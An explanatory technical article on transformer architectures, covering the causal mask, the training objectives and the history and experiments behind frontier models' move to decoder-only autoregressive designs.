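# Why frontier AI systems are decoder-only autoregressive language models, and what that means for their behaviour

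## The three designs and the terms needed to compare them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Almost all leading AI systems of 2026 generate text with the same kind of language model, called a decoder-only autoregressive model. It produces its output one piece at a time, computes each piece only from the text before it, and uses a single stack of layers to process both the user's prompt and the reply.

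The layers are those of the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original had two stacks, an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. In 2018 OpenAI built its first GPT model from the decoder alone, and Google built BERT from the encoder alone. These three designs are called encoder-decoder, decoder-only and encoder-only. Why the decoder-only design displaced the other two, and which traits of today's systems come from it, depend on fairly small differences in wiring.

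### Tokens, layers and attention

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be punctuation or a space. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how language models are scored. The examples below use the same sentence, with each word treated as one token.

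The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so information from lower layers carries through. At the top, the model converts a position's vector into one score for each vocabulary entry and turns the scores into probabilities. One run through this whole process is called a forward pass.

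Attention itself is a weighted average. From each position's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the key of another, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives a score for how much the first position should take from the second. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The position's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With queries, keys and values packed into matrices Q, K and V, this becomes:

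Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because vectors with more entries give larger scores, and large scores push softmax into a region where training barely changes anything. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, and the original model had eight per layer.

### The causal mask

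As written, the formula lets every position draw on every other. That is a problem for a model meant to write, because at the moment it writes "like", the word "chocolate" does not yet exist. The causal mask imposes the same condition during training, when the whole text is already there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the mask as a matrix M that the layer adds to the scores:

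softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

For the four-word sentence, M looks like this. Each row represents the position the layer is computing, and each column represents a position it might use information from.

| | I | really | like | chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **really** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **like** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **chocolate** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding zero leaves a score unchanged, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the scores in the row for "like" are 1, 0, 2 and 3. Without the mask, the weights are 0.09, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.64, so most of the new vector for "like" comes from "chocolate". With the mask, they are 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 and 0. Because every layer applies the mask, information from a later word cannot reach an earlier position, even indirectly through several layers.

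The names "encoder" and "decoder" now indicate little more than whether a transformer has the mask. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines a transformer without the mask as an encoder and one with it as a decoder. The word "decoder" is left over from translation, and a decoder-only model has no encoder whose output it could decode.

### Four arrangements of one sentence

Let "I really" be the prompt and "like chocolate" the reply.

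An encoder-only model takes in all four words at once, with no mask, and returns one vector per word. A developer can feed those vectors to a small classifier, such as one that predicts whether the sentence is favourable. Encoder-only models are poorly suited to writing text. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) left them out of its comparison because they return only as many tokens as they receive.

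In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads "I really" in both directions. The decoder then writes "like" and "chocolate" under a causal mask. Each decoder layer also has an extra step called cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's finished output.

A decoder-only model does not distinguish between prompt and reply. It treats the four words as one sequence and applies the mask to all of it, so the vector for "I" does not depend on "really", even though the user supplied both words together. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the encoder-decoder model T5, calls the resulting representation of the prompt "unnecessarily limited". It also tests a fix, the prefix language model, which keeps the single stack but removes the mask from the prompt.

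| Position | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Prefix model | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | all four words | I, really | I, really | I |
| **really** | all four words | I, really | I, really | I, really |
| **like** | all four words | I, really (by cross-attention), like | I, really, like | I, really, like |
| **chocolate** | all four words | I, really (by cross-attention), like, chocolate | all four words | all four words |

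The encoder-decoder and prefix columns match. The two models differ in that an encoder-decoder has separate weights for reading and writing, while a prefix model uses one set for both. A prefix model differs even less from a decoder-only model. Wang and colleagues converted trained models from one to the other by switching the mask and training them a while longer. Yi Tay, a former Google researcher, concludes in *What happened to BERT & T5?* that encoder-decoder, decoder-only and prefix models "are not that different altogether". That is a fair description of their architecture, but it leaves open whether the small differences have large effects.

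### What the model learns to predict

The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. It is an identity, with no approximation in it and no assumption about language, so a model that can only ever give probabilities for the next token still defines a probability for every possible text. Next-token prediction trains the model to make these factors large on real text. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With invented probabilities, and a marker for the start of the text placed before the first word:

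| Token | Given | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | start of text | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | I really | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001. The losses sum to 9.21 and average 2.30, and training adjusts the model to reduce this average. Raising *e* to the average gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model does as well on this sentence as one that split its probability evenly among ten tokens at every step.

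OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently published such figures for their own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent, because each can be calculated from the other, and proposes that AI developers use them as a common measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed Pachocki's data on 13 OpenAI models, all scored on the same body of the company's unpublished code. Average loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) by about 17 percent. Such figures can be compared only when the models are scored on the same text.

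During training, the model always gets the true earlier tokens. Even if it gave "like" a low probability after "I really", it still predicts the fourth word from "I really like". This is called teacher forcing. Together with the causal mask, it makes training parallel, because one forward pass computes the predictions at all positions and the mask keeps each prediction from using the token being predicted.

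Without the mask, that scheme fails because the position that should predict "like" could copy it from the next position. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as each word being able to "see itself" indirectly, and avoids it with masked-token prediction, which trains the model to recover only a randomly chosen 15 percent of the tokens. A blank marker replaced the chosen token 80 percent of the time, a random token replaced it 10 percent of the time, and the token stayed unchanged the other 10 percent. Blank markers never occur when people later use the model, so training only on them would have widened the gap between training and use.

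T5's training used span corruption, a variant suited to a model that can generate text. It also removes 15 percent of the tokens, but it replaces each run of neighbouring removed tokens with one marker, and the model writes out the missing runs in order. Prefix language modelling cuts a text at a random point and scores the model only on its predictions of the tokens after the cut.

| Objective | The model receives | The model must produce | Share of tokens scored |
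|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | I really like chocolate (causal mask) | each word from those before it | all |
| Prefix | I really | like chocolate | about half, on average |
| Masked-token | I (blank) like chocolate | "really", in place | 15% in BERT |
| Span corruption | I (gap) chocolate | (gap) really like (end) | 15% in T5 |

Tay objects to the common practice of pairing each objective with one architecture. Tay points out that span corruption rearranges the data, that the model still generates its target from left to right, and that a decoder-only model can learn from the rearranged text as well as an encoder-decoder can. The T5 paper trained encoder-decoder, prefix and decoder-only models on both span corruption and ordinary next-token or prefix prediction.

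### From trained network to assistant

An autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, each based on the text before it. Given "I really like", the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most likely token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling), then appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the draw yields "trains" instead of "chocolate", the model computes every later token from text that includes "trains". The text the model works from at each step, including its own earlier output, is its context. When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, a practice called chain of thought, that reasoning becomes context for the answer.

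The causal mask saves a lot of computation. Because no position draws on a later one, the keys and values for "I really like" stay the same whatever follows, so the software can store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model then computes only that token's query, key and value, and compares the query with each stored key. Without the mask, each new token would change the vectors of all the tokens before it, and the model would have to recompute them every time.

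A base model is the network produced by training on large text collections. It continues text and, as an explainer on Raschka's site, *next token prediction*, notes, has had no training aimed specifically at following instructions or being helpful. Developers add those qualities in post-training, partly through further next-token training on example conversations, often with the loss counted only on the assistant's words, and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss measures the raw base model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Tracing a finished system's behaviour to next-token prediction therefore also requires accounting for post-training.

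### Four choices that often run together

"Autoregressive", "causal", "decoder-only" and "next-token predictor" refer to four separate design decisions, though people often use them as synonyms. An autoregressive model generates text token by token, a causal model masks later positions, a decoder-only model uses one stack of layers, and a next-token predictor is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. For each decision, someone has built a model that uses a different approach.

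| Model | Writes token by token | Causal mask | Single stack | Next-token loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | no | yes | no |
| Original Transformer | yes | decoder only | no | yes, on the translation |
| T5 | yes | decoder only | no | no, span corruption |
| Prefix model | yes | reply only | yes | optional, on the reply |
| ENTP | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes |

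The least familiar row is ENTP, short for encoder-only next-token prediction. In *ENTP*, Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next token without a causal mask. They hid later words by giving the model only the first two words to predict the third, then running it afresh on the first three to predict the fourth. The models learned to write text this way, so neither autoregressive writing nor the next-token loss requires the mask. The mask does reduce the computation needed for both. With the mask and a cache, the work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text, while in ENTP it grows with the square of the length.

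The table also shows that decoder-only models are not the only autoregressive design. "Attention Is All You Need" describes the 2017 Transformer, an encoder-decoder, as autoregressive, and T5 is too. Diffusion language models differ from both designs because they refine all the positions in a block of text together instead of writing one token at a time. If today's assistants cannot take back a word once they have produced it, the adoption of decoder-only models is not the cause, because T5 cannot do so either. Decoder-only models differ from T5 in applying a mask to the prompt, which makes them process the start of a question without any information from its end.

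## What developers chose from 2017 to 2026 and the reasons they gave

Vaswani and colleagues gave the first Transformer an encoder and a decoder because most competitive models for turning one sequence into another already had both. They wanted to remove recurrence. A recurrent network processes a text position by position, so a computer cannot work on all the positions of a training example at once. Attention removes that limit and connects any two positions in one step, however far apart. Their larger translation model trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors.

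### Dropping the encoder to fit longer inputs

In January 2018 a Google team that included two of the Transformer's inventors removed the encoder (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018, *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*). They trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. Inputs ran to 11,000 tokens, while outputs were typically under 500. The team joined each input and output into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and trained a single decoder to predict every next token.

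Removing the encoder cut the number of parameters almost in half. It also gave the model more to learn from, because the model had to predict the input as well as the article. Liu and colleagues suspected that when both texts are in the same language, an encoder and a decoder learn much of the same information. The decoder-only design began as a way to handle long documents. Their encoder-decoder could not learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, when the processors ran out of memory.

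### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI adopted the design later that year for a different purpose. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the first GPT model and cited Liu and colleagues for its "Transformer decoder". They wanted to make up for a shortage of labelled data for language tasks, not to build a system that writes. They first trained the model on ordinary text from more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

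For GPT-1 (2018), OpenAI chose a Transformer over a recurrent network because it handles long-range connections in text better. The researchers also wanted to change the network as little as possible from task to task, so they arranged each task's input as a single sequence and added one output layer. When a task compared two sentences that had no natural order, they ran the model on both orders and added the results. GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks.

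Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin and colleagues objected that reading in one direction is "sub-optimal for sentence-level tasks" and could seriously hurt performance in question answering, where the words on both sides of a position matter. They made their smaller model the same size as GPT for comparison. It averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against GPT's 75.1, although its training data also included Wikipedia. Both teams were building models to be fine-tuned for understanding text, and BERT's developers had the stronger argument for that purpose.

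### From fine-tuning to prompting

OpenAI kept the decoder for GPT-2 but changed the goal. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues called existing systems "narrow experts" and set out to build a model that could perform many tasks zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of any of them.

Their reasoning starts from what a general system has to estimate:

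p(output | input, task)

A single text can contain the task, the input and the output. A translation example can be written as "translate to French", then an English text, then its French version. Web pages already contain rough versions of such sequences, for example a French phrase followed by an explanation of its meaning in English. A model that predicts every token of these pages has to predict the translations too. The loss on the answer is part of the loss on the whole sequence, so a model that predicted every token as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible. Training may not get near that point, and in small preliminary experiments the models learned much more slowly this way than from labelled examples.

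Radford and colleagues said their work was partly inspired by Liu's team, whose model was trained to write Wikipedia articles but also learned to translate names between languages. They could get GPT-2 to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end. The summaries were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and the team described zero-shot performance as far from usable in practice. OpenAI kept the one-directional design, but the team wrote that it was unclear whether more data and a larger model would make up for its main known weakness, the inefficiency that BERT had demonstrated.

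Google's T5, also from 2019, was similarly meant to handle every task in one format. Its developers set up all tasks with text as both input and output. For a task that asks for a similarity score between 1 and 5, for example, the model writes a string such as "2.6". They left out encoder-only models, which are poorly suited to writing. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* says they chose an encoder-decoder because it gave good results on both writing and classification. But they planned to fine-tune the model for each task and said that zero-shot use was not their focus.

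Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) argued explicitly against fine-tuning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They pointed out that fine-tuning can require thousands of labelled examples for each new task, while people usually need only an instruction or a few examples, and that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it. They therefore put the instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and performance with examples in the prompt improved quickly as models got larger.

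Brown and colleagues used an autoregressive model for GPT-3 because it is "straightforward to both sample and compute likelihoods with this model class". GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that this might be because it could not read in both directions. They expected a bidirectional model of the same size to be stronger after fine-tuning, and they recommended building one.

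### BLOOM, PaLM and Llama

The clearest record of a team choosing between the designs comes from BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that the open research collaboration BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that every leading language model above 100 billion parameters was decoder-only by then, despite T5's results in favour of encoder-decoders. BigScience found no systematic comparison of the designs for zero-shot use, so some of its members, Wang and colleagues, ran one after most of the field had already settled on decoder-only models.

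Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that they expected few people to fine-tune a model as large as BLOOM, so they judged designs by zero-shot performance. Decoder-only models trained on next-token prediction did best on that measure straight after pretraining. Encoder-decoders did best after fine-tuning on many tasks at once, so the team noted that it could convert BLOOM into a prefix-style model later. A team planning that kind of fine-tuning could have chosen an encoder-decoder based on the same results.

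Existing tools and habits also mattered. Le Scao and colleagues didn't have the budget to explore every possible design, and they described themselves as practitioners testing "off-the-shelf" solutions. They started from GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's training settings. BLOOM's model card, in *Stronger Together* (2023), describes the architecture as modified from "Megatron-LM GPT2", the version of GPT-2 in a widely used software library for training large models.

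Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, came out in April 2022. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of architectures, describes it as a typical decoder-only Transformer with changes to individual components, such as how it represents positions. Google had developed both BERT and T5, so it had experience with the alternatives. PaLM's developers gave much the same reason as GPT-3's: models like BERT and T5 need many labelled examples and further training for each task.

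Meta's developers described their approach to Llama in 2023 as similar to that of GPT-3 and PaLM, and concentrated on data, model size and refinements to the layers. With Llama 3 in 2024, they did explain one architectural choice, using the whole network for every token instead of a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only some parts of the network. By then developers were debating variations within the decoder-only design.

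### Unification and path dependence

In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, Tay, who worked on several of Google's models in this period, attributes BERT's decline to unification, writing that "people wanted to do all tasks at once". BERT needs a separate output layer for each kind of task, while a model that writes text can express any answer in words. T5 writes text, and it could also learn from filling in gaps, as BERT did. Developers who wanted only a representation of a text found that T5's encoder alone gave results competitive with BERT's, so there was little reason to build a very large BERT.

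The GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3 papers support this account, since all three teams said they wanted a common format for many tasks. But the account does not explain why decoder-only models then displaced T5, which already had such a format. Tay describes autoregressive models in general, including T5, replacing BERT.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) offer a second explanation, for that later step, in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They argue that the shift "mostly results from the success of GPT models" and not from any inability of encoder-decoders. They think the field moved quickly, without rigorously comparing how the two designs scale, and may have overlooked the potential of encoder-decoders. This is an argument from path dependence, the tendency of an early success to shape later choices even when the alternatives are as good.

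BLOOM, with its GPT-2 code and GPT-3 settings, fits the pattern well. Developers reused even small parts, as when Meta's OPT model, like GPT-3, used GPT-2's tokenizer. But ease of access doesn't fully explain their choices, because they spent heavily to reproduce GPT-3 when they could have downloaded T5. The journal version of the BLOOM paper, *BLOOM* (2024), notes that BERT and T5 had a long history of open release, while most large autoregressive models had stayed private until recently.

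Developers chose decoder-only models between 2020 and 2022 largely because GPT-3 performed well from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning. The design probably contributed to that success. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, encoder-decoders were far behind decoder-only models on zero-shot and few-shot tasks after pretraining. But they caught up after training on instructions, and every major assistant now goes through extensive post-training, so the original reason for choosing decoder-only models may matter much less for GPT-3's successors.

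Papers and participants' accounts are good evidence for the order of events and the reasons people were willing to publish, but weaker evidence about private considerations, such as the cost of replacing software that already worked. They also cannot settle which design would be better today if developers had put equal effort into both, because that requires controlled experiments.

### Public knowledge of frontier models in late 2026

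OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their leading models, but their older documents are more informative. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report described a Transformer-style model trained to predict the next token, though OpenAI withheld further details, citing competition and safety. Google wrote the same year that its first Gemini models built on Transformer decoders. Anthropic's early research papers, from 2021 onward, described decoder-only models. In 2025 OpenAI publicly released the weights of its gpt-oss models and described them as autoregressive Transformers that build on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

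The evidence about the models of late 2026 is mostly indirect. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published imply that predicting text is still central to their training. But an encoder-decoder can also have a pretraining loss, so these figures do not show whether a model has a single stack or a separate encoder and decoder.

Pricing is a better clue. All three companies have offered discounts when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, because their systems can reuse the key-value cache. This is consistent with a causal mask, since without one a new question at the end of the prompt would invalidate the cache.

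The leading closed models are therefore very likely decoder-only and autoregressive, but this is an inference, and outsiders know much less about the details. The companies could be mixing different kinds of layers, or removing the mask within an image, as Google does in its open-weight Gemma 3. They could also be adding other training objectives, such as filling in gaps, which a decoder-only model can be trained to do. Tay thinks Google's PaLM 2 was probably the largest publicly disclosed model to combine this objective with next-token prediction.

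### Models that replace some of the attention

Several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have replaced most of their standard attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers. These layers bring back a form of the recurrence that the 2017 Transformer removed, but they can be trained in parallel.

The simplest version is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. If q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, the output at position t is

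oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ, summed over all positions i up to t

and the same sum can be written as

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The matrix S is a running summary of the text so far. Each new token adds to it, so the model no longer needs the individual keys and values. If keys and values have 128 entries each, S holds 16,384 numbers whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. Storing the keys and values separately takes 256 numbers per token, so the total exceeds the size of S after 64 tokens. But a summary of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a long text. Newer versions let the model fade or overwrite old content, and developers usually keep some full attention layers so that the model can look up exact earlier tokens.

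| Model | Developer and date | Replacement layers | Share of layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs, March 2024 | Mamba, a recurrent design | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax, January 2025 | Linear attention | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet, a linear design | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, October 2025 | A refinement of Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |

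MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025, after finding that its earlier hybrid design became weaker at multi-step reasoning as the model grew.

All these models still generate text from left to right, one token at a time. The running summary contains only information from earlier tokens, so the new layers don't need a causal mask to block later ones. Hybrid models therefore change how context is stored, but not the direction in which information flows. Diffusion language models such as Google's DiffusionGemma depart further from the standard design.

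### Where encoders remain in use

Encoders remain common in tasks that do not require writing text. In search, an encoder can convert each document into a single vector in advance. When a query arrives, the system converts it too and looks for the nearest document vectors. Google began using BERT to interpret search queries in 2019. In December 2024, Answer.AI, LightOn and others released ModernBERT, an updated encoder for search and classification that can process texts of about 8,000 tokens.

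Classification is the other main use, especially where a system has to check large amounts of text with little compute. Meta's Prompt Guard, a 2024 model that screens inputs for attempts to manipulate an AI system, is an encoder with only 86 million parameters. An assistant that writes with a decoder-only model may therefore use an encoder to screen its input.

Developers also still use encoder-decoders, mainly where the input and output are different kinds of data. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper uses an encoder for the audio and a decoder to write the transcript. Google also returned to the design for text in 2025, when it released T5Gemma, a family of encoder-decoders adapted from its decoder-only Gemma 2 models.

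Developers also use decoder-only models for search. BigScience fine-tuned a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM to produce vectors for multilingual retrieval, and Alibaba built its 2025 Qwen3 Embedding models from decoder-only models. A company that has already trained a large decoder can adapt it for search at little extra cost, even though search gives no reason to prevent a model from using the end of a document when it processes the beginning.

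## Training experiments that compare the designs

An ideal experiment would train each design from scratch on the same text, with everything else equal. This is impossible for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models because they cannot match in both size and computation.

Researchers comparing the two designs have to choose whether to match parameters or computation, and the choice can change which design performs better. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* explains why they can't match both. For a text with 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens, a 12-layer decoder-only model runs every layer on all 200 tokens, which takes 2,400 steps. An encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack also takes 2,400 steps, because its encoder runs on the input and its decoder on the output, but its 24 layers have about twice the parameters. Halving both stacks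 would make the parameters about equal but also halve the computation.

### Fine-tuning on one task at a time

In 2019, T5's developers compared several versions of the model, built from 12-layer stacks the size of BERT's smaller model. They pretrained each version with span corruption and fine-tuned it separately on each task. The tasks included GLUE, the harder SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

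| Design | Parameters | Computation | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | double | full | 83.3 | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| Encoder-decoder, one shared set of weights | single | full | 82.8 | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, half the layers | single | half | 80.9 | 68.4 | 77.6 |
| Prefix model | single | full | 81.8 | 68.1 | 78.9 |
| Decoder-only | single | full | 74.7 | 55.0 | 61.1 |

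The full encoder-decoder did best on all three, but its extra parameters contributed little. When the encoder and decoder shared their weights, the GLUE score fell by less than half a point. The mask had a much larger effect. The prefix model and the decoder-only model are the same size and differ only in whether the input is masked. Removing that mask raised the GLUE score by 7.1 points, out of a gap of 8.6 between decoder-only and encoder-decoder. On SuperGLUE, removing it raised the score by 13.1 points, out of a gap of 16.3.

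The team also pretrained every version on ordinary text prediction. On GLUE, the prefix model then scored 79.7, the encoder-decoder 79.6 and the decoder-only model 73.8. Compared with text prediction, span corruption had raised the encoder-decoder's score by almost four points and the decoder-only model's by less than one. These results made a decoder-only model a poor choice for a developer who planned to fine-tune a small model for each task, but they don't cover zero-shot use.

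### Zero-shot performance before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot use directly, with much larger models. They trained decoder-only, prefix and encoder-decoder models, each on span corruption and on ordinary text prediction. They trained each model on 168 billion tokens of web text, using about 15 petaflop-days of computation. To keep computation equal, they gave the encoder-decoders 11 billion parameters and the other models 4.8 billion. The number of tokens the models learned from still differed, because only next-token prediction scores every token.

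Two sets of tests measured the models' performance. EleutherAI, an open research group, had assembled the first largely from the tasks and prompts in the GPT-3 paper. After pretraining, the decoder-only model scored 44.2 percent on this set, the prefix model 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9, compared with 33 for random guessing. The second set came from T0, an earlier encoder-decoder that its developers had fine-tuned on many tasks at once. The three models scored between 41.7 and 42.4 on it, and random guessing scores 41.7, so these tests could not distinguish the models at this stage.

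The team then fine-tuned all six models on T0's training tasks, using 13 billion tokens, and tested them again without examples.

| Design | Pretraining objective | EleutherAI set | T0 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Prefix model | Span corruption | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Decoder-only | Next-token | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix model | Prefix | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Decoder-only | Span corruption | 47.1 | 50.3 |
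| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The results after fine-tuning in this study are more mixed than the common summary that encoder-decoders win. One encoder-decoder came first and another came last, and they differed only in their pretraining objective. The winner led the standard decoder-only model by 9.2 points on the T0 set but by only 0.9 on the EleutherAI set.

Each set of tests was also somewhat better suited to one of the contenders. The T0 prompts came from the same project as the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's researchers had hand-tuned many of the EleutherAI prompts for GPT-3, and those prompts tend to phrase a task as text to continue. Wang and colleagues checked whether this wording explained the decoder-only lead and found that the choice of tasks mattered more. Much of the difference came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. This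 is next-token prediction, so a model trained only on that has an advantage.

### Scaling from 150 million to 8 billion parameters

Testing one model size cannot show whether a gap grows or shrinks as models get larger, so Zhang and colleagues trained both designs at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on a 1.6-trillion-token dataset. Wang's team had given the encoder-decoder twice the parameters, which Zhang's team considered arguably unfair, so they matched parameters instead. This left the encoder-decoder with about half the computation of the decoder-only model. The encoder-decoder read the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence and learned to predict the next 1,024, while the decoder-only model learned from all 2,048.

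Perplexity tends to fall as a power of the computation C spent on training:

perplexity ≈ a · C⁻ᵇ

The exponent *b* sets how fast a design improves, and *a* sets its starting level. Zhang and colleagues found similar exponents for the two designs, whether they measured against computation or parameters. The decoder-only models predicted text better by a steady margin when both designs had the same number of parameters, but the two curves nearly overlapped when both used the same amount of computation.

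They also looked for the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest perplexity that any of the models reached for a given amount of computation. The encoder-decoder had a slight edge at the smallest budgets, but decoder-only models had the lowest perplexity at almost all the others. Both designs were tested on predicting the second half of a text from the first, which is exactly what the encoder-decoder had been trained to do, so the test format can't explain the decoder-only models' advantage. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction makes better use of the training tokens.

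The gap in perplexity was small, but the gap on practical tasks was not. These are the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, pretrained | 20.0 | 35.1 |
| Decoder-only, pretrained | 31.1 | 43.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, instruction-tuned | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder-only, instruction-tuned | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder-only, instruction-tuned with two-way attention over the input | 63.0 | 62.5 |

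Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder's zero-shot score rose by only two points between the smallest and the largest model, while the decoder-only score rose by ten. Tuning both designs on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions, eliminated the gap.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the decoder-only models had led mainly because the tests resembled their pretraining, not because they were more capable. One comparison in their data supports this. The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder scored 20.0 on zero-shot tasks and the 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model scored 28.1, although the two had similar perplexity. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that FLAN is large enough to have taught a weaker model what it lacked. Which explanation is right would make little practical difference to a developer who was going to do the tuning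 anyway.

"Parity" is also an average over uneven results. On zero-shot tasks, the tuned encoder-decoder led by 4.9 points at 1 billion parameters, trailed by 3.7 at 2 billion, and led by 1.4 at 8 billion. Swings that large suggest that the 1.4-point lead means little. The better design also depended on the task, with the encoder-decoder well ahead on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and the decoder-only model ahead on the science questions of ARC.

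### Two-way attention over the input

In the study's most informative test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers removed the causal mask from the input while instruction-tuning the pretrained decoder-only models. This in effect turned each one into a prefix model at the last stage of training.

Zero-shot scores rose at all five sizes, by between 2.3 and 6.4 points, and each of these models beat the encoder-decoder of the same size. Few-shot scores improved less reliably and fell slightly at 4 billion parameters. This fits T5's result from six years earlier. Much of the encoder's benefit in an encoder-decoder seems to come from reading the input in both directions, which a single stack can also do.

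Wang's team had tried almost the same change in 2022 and saw no meaningful effect. On the T0 set, their decoder-only model scored 52.1 with the mask on the input and 52.0 without it. The disagreement may be due to the length of tuning, which was 10,000 steps for Wang's team and 190,000 for Zhang's. A network trained only to read from left to right probably needs time to learn to use information from the other direction. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the length of tuning.

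Two-way attention did not reduce the computation that the decoder-only model needed. The encoder-decoder still processed more examples per second, in training and in use, and gave better results for a given amount of computation. So the best choice after tuning depended on whether a developer was limited by memory or by computation.

### Converting one design into another

The initial choice of design matters less if a developer can convert a finished model to another design with little extra training. Wang and colleagues measured how much training they saved by converting between decoder-only and prefix models instead of starting from scratch.

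Converting a prefix model trained on span corruption into a decoder-only model took 105 billion tokens to match the next-token prediction of a decoder-only model trained from scratch on 168 billion. The opposite conversion saved a larger share of tokens, since a decoder-only model needed only 30 percent as many as a new prefix model to learn span corruption. A team could therefore train one model of each kind with about 1.3 times the tokens needed for one.

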